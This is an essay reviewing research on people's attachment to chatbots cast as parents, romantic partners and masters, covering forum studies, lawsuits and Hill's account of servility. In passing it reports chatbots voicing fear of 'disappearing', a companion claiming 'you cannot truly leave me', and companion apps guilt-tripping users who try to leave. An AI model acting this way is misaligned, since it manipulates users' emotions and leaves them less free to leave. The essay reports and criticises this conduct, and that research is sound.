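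Frequent use is weak evidence of seeking closeness, since people also check their email all day. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports on a study in which users' bonds with chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, point out that an infant has to cry or crawl to reach its mother, whereas a chatbot is available at almost any hour with very little effort. A user's desire for closeness therefore becomes visible only when something blocks access to the chatbot.

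Sharma and colleagues describe some Claude users who, besides keeping memory files, built checks to verify a persona's identity and planned how to move it to another company's platform. One of the illustrative lines is "I must save him." These users evidently would not accept an equally good chatbot as a substitute, and Bowlby's theory requires that preference for one figure. But they belong to the group with severe attachment and are a very small minority.

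Comfort in distress is easier to find. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) draw on decades of research on close relationships in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* and accept that chatbots can respond in ways people experience as supportive. There is little reason to doubt that many users feel better after talking to one.

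A safe haven is also supposed to calm people enough that they can get on with other things. The relief didn't last in one group of Claude conversations, where users asked variations of "will I be okay?" over 50 to 200 or more exchanges, although they had already received an answer. These users resemble Ainsworth's anxious infants, who went to their mothers for comfort but couldn't settle. Attachment may not be the explanation, since people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder also repeatedly seek reassurance from doctors and search engines.

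The evidence is weakest for the secure base, which matters most for judging a parent-like chatbot, and Lakhan calls that evidence tentative. Liu and colleagues found that more attached users were less lonely (−0.32), happier (0.41) and clearer about who they were (0.51), and that these traits went with more social activity offline. A secure base would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency among confident, sociable people to form warm ties with whatever they talk to. Selection may also play a part, because people who found a companion app useless or upsetting are unlikely to become long-term users.

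The University of Washington survey has a different limitation. One of its items is about feeling more capable of complex tasks "with ChatGPT's assistance", and people might give similar answers about a calculator. People show that they have a secure base by what they go off and do for themselves. A man who rehearses a difficult phone call to his brother with a chatbot, and then makes the call, may be using the chatbot as a secure base. He isn't exploring for himself if he sends his brother a message that the chatbot wrote.

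Software updates have provided something close to an experiment on separation distress. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before and after two changes, Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and the arrival of GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum.

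What users wrote is stronger evidence than the rise in negative posts, since customers complain whenever a company takes away something they like. In both forums, users described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Smaller studies have found similar reactions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian project that interviewed 25 Replika users over time and found that updates and glitches could set off grief and end the relationship.

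De Freitas notes that posts are not clinical assessments and that people who write on these forums probably react more strongly than the average user. The Replika users had also lost a sexual partner, so their reactions are weak evidence about people who want a parent. The ChatGPT case is more relevant, because many users had lost warmth and encouragement.

Lakhan suggests an experiment to distinguish missing a companion from missing a useful tool. Researchers would compare a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant, matching their abilities, speed and access to the user's information as closely as possible. A person who missed only the tool should be satisfied with the unfamiliar assistant.

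### Whether to call it attachment

The fullest statement of the strict view is a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist in Istanbul, with Attila Szabo and other colleagues. They compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with the psychological definitions of attachment and behavioural addiction, and concluded that the studies did not show either. According to Dolan, they complain that researchers do not clearly separate attachment from companionship, from the sense that somebody is present, or from the one-sided ties people form to celebrities. They also object to grouping a robot dog with a chatbot that can discuss a user's divorce. They see a wide spectrum of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to disorder.

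The review's authors disclose a flaw in their method. They no longer have the detailed records of their original database search, so they went back and checked every included source. They dropped a dissertation and a technical survey, and added a study they had overlooked. Another team couldn't repeat the search exactly, and the authors don't present their 12 studies as a complete set. This doesn't undermine their reading of those studies, but one good demonstration of all four functions outside those 12 would be enough to change the overall conclusion.

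The review also covers work only up to 2025. De Freitas's comparison of the two updates, published in 2026, strengthens the case for separation distress but adds no evidence about the secure base. The review therefore still seems right that the evidence falls short of showing attachment, though this doesn't show that there is none.

Other researchers use the word "attachment" more loosely. Shu and colleagues define human-AI attachment as a person's one-way emotional bond with an AI, formed through direct interaction. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a new term for sustained, emotionally invested bonds with technology that responds, or seems to, because the usual descriptions of these bonds as either addiction or harmless company miss much of what is happening.

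Researchers in this camp would probably reply to Impram and Szabo that people have always extended attachment theory to new kinds of bond. Hazan and Shaver extended it from infants to lovers, and others have applied it to pets, religious figures and treasured possessions. A strict test might also exclude some important human relationships, such as a friendship with someone a person turns to in every crisis but rarely thinks about otherwise.

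This is a good defence of the word as a description. If attachment means a warm and lasting bond, many users have one. But researchers also use the term to make predictions based on studies of children and couples, such as that a secure bond gives people the confidence to explore. Those predictions may not hold under the looser definition, so researchers who adopt it have to test each one on chatbot users. The most useful study would follow the same people for a year or more and measure all four functions, including what they attempt away from the chatbot.

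In their survey of the field, Shu and colleagues find that researchers have compared AI to a possession, a pet that ranks below its owner, or another person who is the user's equal. None of these comparisons places the AI above the user. Bowlby's theory, however, is about a weak creature seeking out a stronger one, so a user who calls a chatbot "Mommy" is in this respect closer to the original theory than most of the literature on chatbots is. Shu and colleagues also cite research in which people more readily confided in, and became attached to, agents acting as advisers than agents acting as servants. If that result holds generally, giving a chatbot higher standing may itself encourage a bond.

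### Judging a parent by the child's independence

Parents can send a four-year-old to bed because she can't yet judge when she needs sleep, but this authority is meant to be temporary, and part of their job is to help her learn to judge for herself. One can argue that a chatbot given a parent's authority by its user should serve the same aim, and should be judged by whether the user becomes more able to act without it.

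One advantage of the argument is that it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can love anyone. It also agrees with attachment theory, in which a child with a secure base ventures further. And it identifies a real conflict of interest, because many companion apps make money from continued use. Harvard D3, the university's digital research institute, describes an audit of five major companion platforms in which all five used what De Freitas calls emotional manipulation when users were about to leave, in some cases by making them feel guilty. Most people would think badly of a parent who did this whenever a grown child was about to leave.

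But the standard is too broad. People often lose abilities to technology without being worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. The abilities that should count are closer to the ones parents care about, such as making decisions, calming down after a bad day and asking other people for help.

The users are also mostly adults, and parents of adults have largely stopped raising them. People don't judge a forty-year-old's lunch with their parents by whether it made them more capable. Some people also can't become much more independent. Lakhan points out that digital companionship may be especially valuable to those with limited mobility, difficulty communicating or little access to other support.

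These objections suggest that the standard should depend on what the chatbot does. If it only comforts someone, it should not leave them less able to manage. If it also directs them, by granting permission or telling them what to do, it should leave them more able to manage, because it has taken on the part of parenthood that is supposed to end. The student who asked "Daddy" whether she could go to bed was getting direction, so by this standard a reply that left the decision to her would have been better than one that gave permission, even if she enjoyed it less.

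A harder case is a woman of 35 whose parents seldom noticed whether she had eaten. She has a chatbot call her "little one", ask about her dinner and praise her for getting through the day. She knows it is a program and finds it comforting. Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani (2025), in *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, would see a risk here, because they argue that people with insecure attachment may project unmet needs onto a responsive machine, and that repeated exchanges can then reinforce what they expect of it. Their paper is mainly theoretical and can't predict what will happen to her.

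The arrangement passes if after six months she is eating better and has started to see friends again, and fails if she can't decide on dinner without asking the chatbot and has stopped answering her sister's calls. The case is more awkward if nothing changes except that her evenings are less bleak. This would be a failure under the original argument, which seems unreasonable, because she is an adult who has found some comfort without losing any of her ability to run her own life. Under the split standard it is acceptable, provided that the chatbot's questions about dinner don't turn into instructions.

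Her history also raises a problem with independence as a goal. Children whose parents neglect them often learn to look after themselves far too early, and she may have been more self-reliant than was good for her. If she has never felt able to lean on anyone, telling her to need the chatbot less could sound like what she heard at home. The aim should be for her to manage without the chatbot. She can do that and still rely on other people, and learning to rely on them might be the greater achievement for her.

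It is unclear whether a chatbot could help her get there. Wang and colleagues note that attachment styles are moderately stable but can change with new relationships, especially in young adulthood, and they suggest that chatbots might change them too. A patient, attentive chatbot might teach her that asking for comfort is safe. But it is never tired or busy and needs nothing from her, so she might learn to expect a kind of attention that no friend can give.

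Lakhan's proposals are a sensible way to monitor such a case, although nobody has yet validated them as a clinical tool. He would separately assess how strong the attachment is, how easily the person can pause or adjust it, and whether their sleep, responsibilities and relationships are suffering. Strong attachment alone would not be a cause for concern. It would be more informative to know whether this woman eats dinner when the service is down than how attached she is.

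She would also face a risk that has little to do with her own behaviour. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them open to harm from what the company does. An update that made the chatbot colder would disappoint most users, but it could be much worse for someone whose parents gave her little attention, and she would need other people to turn to when it happened.

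## The chatbot as romantic partner

Researchers know far more about romances with chatbots than about chatbots cast as parents, because many people in these romances write about them publicly. One of their main meeting places is the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when it had about 27,000 members. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied the forum late in 2025, when it had more than 75,000 members. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments, collected 43 usable survey responses and interviewed 13 people.

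In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in intimate relationships with chatbots. Nearly all were women, and most used the Chinese social platform rednote. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults from Asia, Europe and North America about how such relationships start, deepen and end.

### How the relationships begin

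Most forum members who describe how their relationship began say they weren't looking for love. About 10 per cent of the posts in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' sample described a relationship that began by accident, and 6.5 per cent described one the user had sought. The other posts didn't say how the relationship began. The accidental relationships most often grew out of practical work, such as solving a problem or writing something together. None of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees had set out to find a partner. Some had first used the chatbot for job applications, others for fiction or role-play.

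In several of these accounts, the chatbot was the first to use a romantic word. Two of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said it had suddenly called them "wife", another said it had called him "husband", and a fourth said it had called itself their "boyfriend". They took these moments as the start of the relationship. So the romantic role doesn't always come from the user, at least not openly. After weeks of affectionate messages, "wife" may be a plausible continuation of the text. The user's own messages helped to produce what they experience as a declaration of love.

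Some users ask the chatbot to choose its own name, and many of the people Lee and colleagues heard from said their companions had changed names before settling on one. One forum member opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, then began adding emoji, thank-yous and endearments, and ended up calling it Edgar Bloom.

These stories call for some caution because, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out, people who describe an "organic" beginning also present themselves as sensible people who happened upon love, rather than lonely people who went looking for a substitute. In the Chinese interviews, by contrast, curiosity about a trend was the most common reason for starting. Twenty-one of Pang and colleagues' 30 participants mentioned Lisa, an influencer whose 2024 posts about dating a version of ChatGPT drew more than ten million views. Many participants used apps that offer ready-made characters,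 with romance as one of the options. Drifting from practical use into romance is probably typical with general-purpose assistants and much less so with companion apps.

Others began with a particular person in mind. One woman modelled her chatbot on a man who had turned her down, and wrote into its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked the chatbot whether she could be his girlfriend, it said no, and she felt that he had rejected her again.

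### Keeping a partner who forgets

Because chatbots have limited memory, much of the work of maintaining a relationship with one is keeping records. Lee and colleagues' interviewees kept "memory documents" in Google Docs or note-taking software, where they recorded milestones and described the companion's character. They had to trim these files regularly because the chatbot could take in only so much text. One interviewee kept a statement her companion had written about its own nature, in case she needed to "remind him".

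Some chatbots suggested these documents themselves, or wrote them, and produced messages about a fear of "disappearing". Users tended to interpret this as an instinct for self-preservation, and often felt closer to the chatbot as a result. A character in a story about an artificial lover would say roughly the same things.

When a chatbot loses earlier conversations, users may invent a fictional explanation. One of Pang and colleagues' participants plainly knew that the software had run out of room for an earlier conversation, but she decided that her partner had amnesia after a fictional car crash so that she "wouldn't have to admit" it. Another participant said that keeping up the relationship took energy because she was constantly choosing to overlook the glitches.

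Users also borrow customs from human romances. Forum members celebrate anniversaries with generated pictures of the couple, and some buy rings. One woman's chatbot, Kasper, proposed after five months. She found several rings online, sent it photographs and let it choose. Another member wears a ring for each of her two companions and held what she called "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding". A third user proposed to a chatbot, which refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The user courted it until it accepted.

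### What users mean by "real"

Sharma and colleagues found similar arrangements in conversations with Claude. In one group of conversations with severe attachment, users wrote long instructions setting up a boyfriend, wife or soulmate, with a shared history and detailed conditions for the relationship. In over half the cases, they called the relationship "real" and not role-play.

This is the best evidence that many of these users aren't simply playing a game, but it comes from a language model's summary of one group, and Sharma and colleagues don't give the group's size. It doesn't show what share of all chatbot romances their users consider real. A user who is tired of hearing that Claude is only an AI might also put "this is real, not roleplay" in a set of instructions to stop the chatbot from breaking character.

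A user may say "real" to mean that their feelings are genuine, that the relationship matters in their life, or that the chatbot loves them back. The first two don't require the third. One forum member wrote of her companion, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." Another regularly questioned their chatbot about the code behind its answers and said that this only made the feelings stronger. The forum bans discussion of whether chatbots are conscious because its moderators found that the subject disrupted everything else, so we can't infer what members believe from their silence about it.

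Pang and colleagues asked their 30 participants whether their relationship with the chatbot was virtual or real. Twelve described it as virtual and four as real. The other 14 said that it was both, or that it had begun as virtual and was becoming real. People in the last group had often been in the relationship for longer. This could be because people come to see the relationship differently over time, or because those who never found it convincing had already ended it.

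In the most extreme cases, users have given up on human partners. Users in a second severe group in Sharma and colleagues' data told Claude that it had "won against real girls", panicked during technical glitches and cried when it used clinical language. A milder group engaged in romantic role-play and also confided things they felt unable to tell anyone else, including their partners.

### What users say they gain, and who gets asked

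Forum members report far more good than harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' classifier labelled 25.4 per cent of posts as showing a clear net benefit and 3.0 per cent as showing net harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2 per cent and better mental health in 6.2 per cent, while 9.5 per cent acknowledged emotional dependency and 4.3 per cent avoidance of real relationships. Lee and colleagues' interviewees spoke of working through trauma, managing their emotions and having somewhere to talk without being judged. Six of the 13 had a history of trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD.

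One forum member with borderline personality disorder said their mind constantly searches for threats and insults when they talk with people. Therapy has taught them ways to counter this, but using them is exhausting. The searching stops when they talk with a companion called Solin, which leaves them more energy for human friends.

Some people have a human partner and a chatbot partner at the same time. Ten of Pang and colleagues' participants had both, as did at least five of Lee and colleagues'. Some spouses approve, but one husband asked his wife to end her chatbot relationship. She told him that she loved the chatbot, but in a different way. A participant in the Chinese study called her husband "the daily necessity" and her chatbot her soulmate.

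The forum posts studied were those that other members had voted to the top, and members come to the forum largely for support, so the figures don't show that eight people were helped for every one harmed. Someone whose romance ended badly has little reason to stay and write about it, and only 1.9 per cent of the posts warned others about risks. The 71 per cent of posts that reported no negative effects presumably include many about something else, such as couple photographs. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the sorting with a second language model, its results matched the first model's only moderately. That disagreement probably doesn't explain the gap between 25 and 3 per cent, but I wouldn't rely on the smaller differences.

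Companion forums also contain less romance than their names suggest. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to code 5,504 posts from eight of these forums. Although his search terms favoured the language of relationships, only 45 per cent of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. In the posts that focused on relationships, romance and companionship each made up about 46 per cent of the discussion, and sex made up 8 per cent.

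Interview samples are also selective. Pang and colleagues accepted only people with an ongoing relationship and at least ten posts or comments about it, which excluded anyone who had ended theirs or posted little about it. The researchers belong to the community they studied, and they acknowledge that this may have made their reading more favourable. In Ma and colleagues' study, some people asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined. Researchers need to hear from people who have left these relationships, and *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) partly addresses this by including past as well as current relationships among its 16 participants.

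Even enthusiasts reported some bad effects. Eight of Pang and colleagues' participants said they had become less inclined to spend time with friends and family. One woman's therapist first suggested that she talk to a chatbot, but later advised her to rely on it less after she had become, in her own words, more selfish.

Pang and colleagues explain these mixed results with what they call the AI Amplifier Effect. They argue that because users shape the chatbot, its replies intensify whatever emotional state they bring to it, so someone trying to heal gets better and someone avoiding people withdraws further. The idea fits their cases, but it would also fit almost any other outcome. One participant, in despair after leaving a violent boyfriend, built a chatbot with his personality, gradually made it supportive, and said she became calmer and more confident. The effect would have explained her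 getting worse just as well. A fair test would record people's state of mind before they start using the chatbot and use that to predict how they will fare.

### Who holds the power

In principle, the user has nearly all the control in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Users can write a companion's personality, change its replies and switch it off. One participant in a study by Pang and colleagues compared herself to a director with absolute control over an actor.

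Many grow uncomfortable with this control as they become attached. Six participants deleted their written instructions because they wanted an independent lover. One of them said that even giving her chatbot a prompt "felt like bullying him". It later told her that the autonomy had always been on its side, "because you cannot truly leave me".

That line is poor evidence that she couldn't leave. Possessive lovers are common in romantic fiction, and a model trained on huge amounts of text can easily imitate one. Users' actions and feelings are more informative. One woman said she often found herself apologising to her chatbot and was losing her sense of agency. A man felt guilty about seeing female friends after his chatbot said it hoped he wouldn't forget it. Another thought abandoning his would be irresponsible. If power is the ability to control another's behaviour, as Brown and Gilman define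 it, these chatbots' replies had some power over their users, whether or not anything in the software wanted it.

The sociologist Willard Waller argued in the 1930s that the partner who cares less about a relationship controls it. A chatbot is an extreme case, since it has nothing to gain or lose from the relationship. But the company benefits when the user stays, and it decides how the chatbot will change. Deleting a companion's instructions doesn't free it, because its character then depends on the company's training instead of the user's wishes.

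The company also holds the record of the relationship. Ma and colleagues found that people became less guarded as intimacy with their AI partners deepened, and that the partners sometimes encouraged them to reveal personal details. Lee and colleagues surveyed 43 people, who rated their own influence on the relationship well above the company's. Ratings of the company's and the companion's influence did not differ significantly, but a survey this small could easily have missed a difference.

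A user can control almost everything about a conversation but has little control over whether the relationship continues. Some users don't mind, like the participant in Pang and colleagues' study who said she could disconnect at any time, or switch to another character if she got bored. Those who do mind can find it hard to leave, partly because they are attached to the companion and partly because some companions discourage users from going.

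### When the partner changes

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of these companions. The company restored access to the older model after protests. On the forums, people who considered themselves married to their chatbots described the sense of loss that De Freitas found in users' posts. One woman wrote that her AI husband of ten months had rejected her for the first time when she told him her feelings, and that she couldn't stop crying. Another user applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to the old model and "get my baby back".

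Lee and colleagues measured the emotional tone of the forum day by day. The tone had been growing slightly more positive before GPT-5's release and grew slightly more negative afterwards, and members' language began to sound less in control. The daily changes were tiny, and the tone dropped little at the release itself. The forum was also growing fast, and at least one member had discovered it through a hostile post about people upset by the update. Newcomers like that could have changed the forum's tone even if nobody's mood had changed.

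One survey respondent, however, was pleased that her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Other users tried to rebuild their partners by giving the new model their old records, or moved them to Claude or Grok. Some succeeded, which suggests that they loved a character and a shared history more than a particular model. Others would not accept a copy. One user reported that GPT-5 had denied being the same companion and refused to pretend otherwise.

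### Whether grief shows dependence

Grief over losing a chatbot doesn't by itself show emotional dependence, which concerns how someone manages their feelings. People grieve for what they value. A man who mourns his wife after forty years of marriage isn't dependent on her in any worrying sense just because he mourns, and the same is true of someone who mourns a chatbot.

The user with borderline personality disorder said of Solin, "I could technically live without him." If that is right, the user might feel real grief after an update without being dependent on Solin. A respondent in Lee and colleagues' survey said that the changes had taken away their "ability to self-manage", which is much closer to dependence. The 13-hour shift is harder to judge, because people also work overtime to visit a partner abroad and are not considered ill for it. It would be more worrying if the shifts went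 on for months and left no time for anyone else.

Someone can also be dependent without grieving. A person who can't calm down at night without a chatbot, but doesn't care which one, would switch to the new model and barely notice. Counting posts about grief would miss that person and include many who were sad for two weeks and then fine.

To tell grief from dependence, researchers would have to follow people through a loss and ask a month later whether they were sleeping, working and turning to friends. The forum studies can't do this because they mostly track posts, not people. The Norwegian project mentioned earlier followed Replika users over time, but only 25 of them. For now, grief after an update is good evidence that the companion mattered to the user, but weak evidence that the user couldn't cope without it. Companies should give people notice even without proof of dependence, and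 Pang and colleagues recommend that they also let people keep their records.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious claims about chatbot romances come from lawsuits. In October 2024, as Pang and colleagues recount, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI after his suicide, which followed months of romantic conversation with one of its chatbots. The suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleged that the company's product contributed to his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it had. A later suit against Google, over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, made a similar allegation about its Gemini assistant, which is also unproven.

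Chat records can show what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, and sometimes the messages are damning in themselves. The records can't easily show what would have happened without the chatbot, because people in distress are more likely to seek comfort from one. Some forum members credit a companion with saving their lives, and they may be right, but they also can't know how they would have managed without it.

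The research also includes almost nothing about users as young as Setzer was. The forum admits only adults, and Ma and colleagues also limited their study to adults, turning away many under-18s who wanted to take part.

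## The chatbot as master: submission, role-play and consent

Adults who hand control to another person may be playing a game, following a sexual interest or living in a relationship they have chosen. People who call a chatbot "Master" can have any of these in mind. Their messages look much like those of someone who really does let the chatbot run their life.

### Masters, owners and gods

Sharma and colleagues describe three groups of conversations with severe authority projection in which users treated Claude as a master, an owner or a god. The quotations are again illustrative.

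In the master and servant group, users called the chatbot "Master" and themselves "servant", "dog" or "possession". One message includes "may this subordinate ask", and in another the user claims to be "useless without Master". Some users used the title once, and others used it for more than 100 exchanges. The conversations covered relationships, money and technical problems, and some included "pet-play", role-play in which an adult acts as an animal with an owner.

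The submissive group is closer to what people usually mean by dominance and submission. Users called themselves "property" or "pet" and asked the chatbot to control or discipline them, sometimes sexually. But the group also includes conversations about finances and physical safety, where a bad instruction can do damage even if the user sees it as part of a game.

Users in the third group treated the chatbot as divine. They addressed it as "goddess", "Lord" or "Archangel Michael", asked it for messages from the spirit world, and sometimes let it settle questions about marriage or work. One name was Nyarlathotep, a god invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and the line "In Your eternal chaos, I place my trust" could come from a story about his worshippers. Another was Prabhupada, the real founder of the Hare Krishna movement. The group therefore probably mixes sincere religion with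 fiction, since someone who serves Lovecraft's god is most likely playing. Someone who believes that an archangel is answering is mistaken about what they are talking to.

When the roles were reversed, users demanded the title "Master" and scripted the chatbot's obedience. Sharma and colleagues think this could still do harm by inflating a user's sense of authority. They also mention possible implications for AI welfare, which would matter if chatbots have interests of their own.

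### Stories in which the user is the weaker party

Popular fiction gives a good reason not to take submissive lines at face value. The best evidence comes from *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Character.AI, where users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. Between April and August 2025 the researchers collected descriptions of 5.76 million characters by about 338,000 creators. They closely examined 1,468 of the most popular characters in English and 1,000 chosen at random, and analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by the platform's users.

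| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Possessive or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

"Intimate" here covers anything from a marriage to a secret crush. Unequal power could be financial, social or physical. In one popular example, the character is a celebrity chief executive and the user is his assistant.

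Kieserman and colleagues coded 26 per cent of the popular characters' descriptions as having a marked power imbalance. The character often held the power, but the researchers didn't separately count the descriptions that put the user in the weaker position. In a few, it was unclear who held more power, so the share with a weaker user is probably somewhat below 26 per cent. The researchers conclude that users want intimate role-play in a position of inferior power. This conclusion fits a substantial minority of the popular characters, but roughly three quarters had no marked imbalance.

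Eight per cent of the popular characters belonged to the mafia or another criminal gang, but Kieserman and colleagues point out that dangerous lovers and kidnappers are also common in romance novels and fan fiction. Few people would conclude that a woman who reads novels about mafia bosses wants a relationship with one. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman describes the characters as a way to explore fantasies with a technology that can respond unexpectedly. Unlike readers of a novel, Character.AI users have to write the heroine's lines themselves.

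This makes submissive words weaker evidence of real submission. A line such as "I belong to you" is evidence of real submission only if people who have really submitted write it more often than people who are role-playing. Both would write it in a scene with a mafia boss, so we learn almost nothing from it there. It is stronger evidence when someone sends it to a general-purpose assistant during a conversation about their pension.

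Some users also role-played for serious reasons. One Reddit user acted out situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, to practise better ways of coping without anyone getting hurt. Someone who read only the transcript might think the user was in crisis.

Kieserman and colleagues studied character descriptions, not conversations, so they can't say how users behaved once a scene began. Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 at the time, so the popularity figures partly reflect teenagers' tastes. In October 2025, the company announced that it would ban under-18s. The conditions for consent discussed below apply only to adults.

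### What makes ceded control consensual

People who practise BDSM (bondage, discipline, dominance, submission, sadism and masochism) have developed customs for giving up control safely. They disagree about the details, but widely agree that partners should negotiate beforehand and set limits, that either can stop at any time, and that the dominant partner is responsible for the other's welfare.

**Negotiation.** A chatbot can recite the rules of BDSM. In Dallas Voice's *Experiment shows AI's shortcomings, dangers*, a writer who teaches classes on leather and BDSM asked ChatGPT about the subject and got a stock warning about consent, limits and dangers. The writer found the warning dull but did not dispute its content, which matched what the classes cover.

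Besides knowing the rules, each side in a negotiation has to be able to refuse. A chatbot has no known wishes of its own, and its training on approval inclines it to accept what the user proposes, so in practice the user sets the terms alone. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the user is the submissive partner, whose limits matter most, and can choose those limits. But a chatbot is less likely than an experienced human partner to say that the user is too drunk tonight or isn't ready for what they've asked for, especially if the user hasn't mentioned drinking.

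A user can write limits into the chatbot's instructions. The model treats these as more text to take into account alongside the rest of the conversation, and in a long scene they may lose their influence or drop out of its memory.

Some Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study complained that characters turned conversations sexual uninvited, and one posted a distressing reply that described sexual coercion. Complaints that the company's filters blocked what users wanted were far more common. Those filters are also limits, but the company sets them and can change them without asking anyone.

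Couples often agree on a "safeword", a word they wouldn't otherwise use, so that "no" can be part of the scene and the safeword can end it. Early chatbots handled refusals badly. Engadget's *The curious sext lives of chatbots* (2016) describes a scripted "Master" that kept answering a user's refusal with the same line, telling them to shut up and slapping them. It had no way to detect that the user had stopped playing.

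Current language models can usually drop a role when a user plainly asks them to, though a bare "stop" in the middle of a scene is still ambiguous. The user can also close the chat window, and the chatbot can't physically prevent them from leaving, so in this respect it is safer than a human stranger.

A good human dominant also stops without being asked if the other person goes quiet or starts to shake. A text chatbot can't detect distress from silence and just waits for the next message. The user can end the conversation by closing the window, but may still feel bound by a promise made to "Master", such as skipping tomorrow's meals.

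**An answerable partner.** Chatbots clearly fail this condition. A person who ignores a safeword can lose their partner and their reputation, and may face prosecution, but nothing comparable can happen to a chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues compare chatbots with doctors, who control patients' access to medicines and much of what patients understand about their health. Because doctors could easily abuse that power, medicine requires them to train in ethics and commit to the patient's interests. A user who gives a chatbot similar power gets no such protection from it.

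The company could take responsibility, but users disagree about whether it should. On the Reddit forums, some blamed Character.AI for unwelcome replies, some blamed whoever had written the character, and others asked what the user had done to provoke the replies. Some creators added disclaimers that they couldn't fully control what their characters would say. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in human relationships. This would be worth trying, although a check-in only protects someone if a worrying answer leads to a change.

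Sometimes a human dominant is behind the software. In financial domination, a submissive gets pleasure from sending money to a dominant, and The Daily Beast's *How AI Chatbots Are Disrupting the Financial Domination Kink* describes professionals who use chatbots to collect it. A client types a command and pays $100 to his "goddess" while she watches Netflix. He can consent to this only if he knows that software is writing the messages. If he thinks she is typing them, he has agreed to an exchange with her, and nobody may notice when he spends more than he can afford.

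The same problem affects the user who believes that Claude is an archangel. All four conditions depend on people knowing who or what they are submitting to. His agreement to obey an angel does not count as consent to obey a language model.

### Whether submission wrongs the user

The best-known argument that voluntary submission can still be wrong is in *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 2012), which the American philosopher Thomas Hill first published in 1973. Hill begins with the puzzle that servility seems to be a moral fault, yet nobody else seems to have any right to complain if servile people sacrifice only their own interests. One of his examples is the Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, lives where he wants to live, and believes that serving him is a wife's proper role.

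Hill's solution is that her fault concerns her rights, not her interests. Hill (2012) later explained in *Self-respect reconsidered* that people can fail to appreciate their equal rights either because they don't know they are equals or because they value that status too little.

1. Every adult has the same basic moral rights, including the right to run their own life.
2. Morality requires people to respect these rights in themselves as well as in others.
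3. People who don't know that they have these rights, or who care too little about them, fail to respect them.
4. A user who submits to a chatbot as "Master" either doesn't know about these rights or cares too little about them.
5. The user therefore fails in a duty to themselves, even if nobody is worse off.

The conclusion matches Hill's view as Stark (1997) summarises it in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*. The idea goes back to Kant, who wrote that someone who makes himself a worm can't complain when people step on him.

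Some philosophers reject the second premise because they doubt that anyone can have duties to themselves. If I owe you money, you can release me from the debt, so if I owe something to myself, I should be able to release myself whenever I like. Hill replies that consent releases people from an obligation only when the person giving it understands their own standing. The Deferential Wife can't waive her right to be treated as an equal if she doesn't believe she has that right. This seems right, and it would apply to a user who sincerely believes they are worthless without "Master".

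The fourth premise is much weaker. Many users who write submissive lines are telling a story, and others submit while knowing they are nobody's inferior. Hill doesn't regard all deference as servile. A wife who knows she is her husband's equal, and has her own good reasons for deferring to him, keeps her self-respect. A user who sets limits, picks the title and decides when the scene will end is exercising the right to run their own life, even if the scene consists of taking orders.

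On Hill's account, servility lies in how people regard their own rights, so a person could be servile towards an object. A user who has really given up their standing to a chatbot is therefore servile even if the chatbot isn't anyone. But one objection to the Deferential Wife's marriage doesn't apply to the chatbot. Her husband benefits from her deference and owes her better, whereas a chatbot, as far as anyone knows, gains nothing. The chatbot isn't exploiting the user, though the company may be.

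A separate objection to submission is that it harms users, whether or not it wrongs them. Someone who obeys a chatbot will sooner or later get a bad order, because the chatbot knows little about their life and nobody checks what it tells them to do. Whether this harms them depends on whether they obey outside the role-play. Sharma and colleagues found a link between authority projection and signs of harm, which is consistent with the argument but, as explained earlier, doesn't establish it.

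Sharma and colleagues also provide much of the opposing argument. They argue that deference disempowers people only when it leads them away from the truth or from their own values. By this definition, an adult who has thought about it and values serving someone could spend every evening taking orders without being disempowered, because serving is acting on those values. The researchers add that such arrangements can create potential for harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

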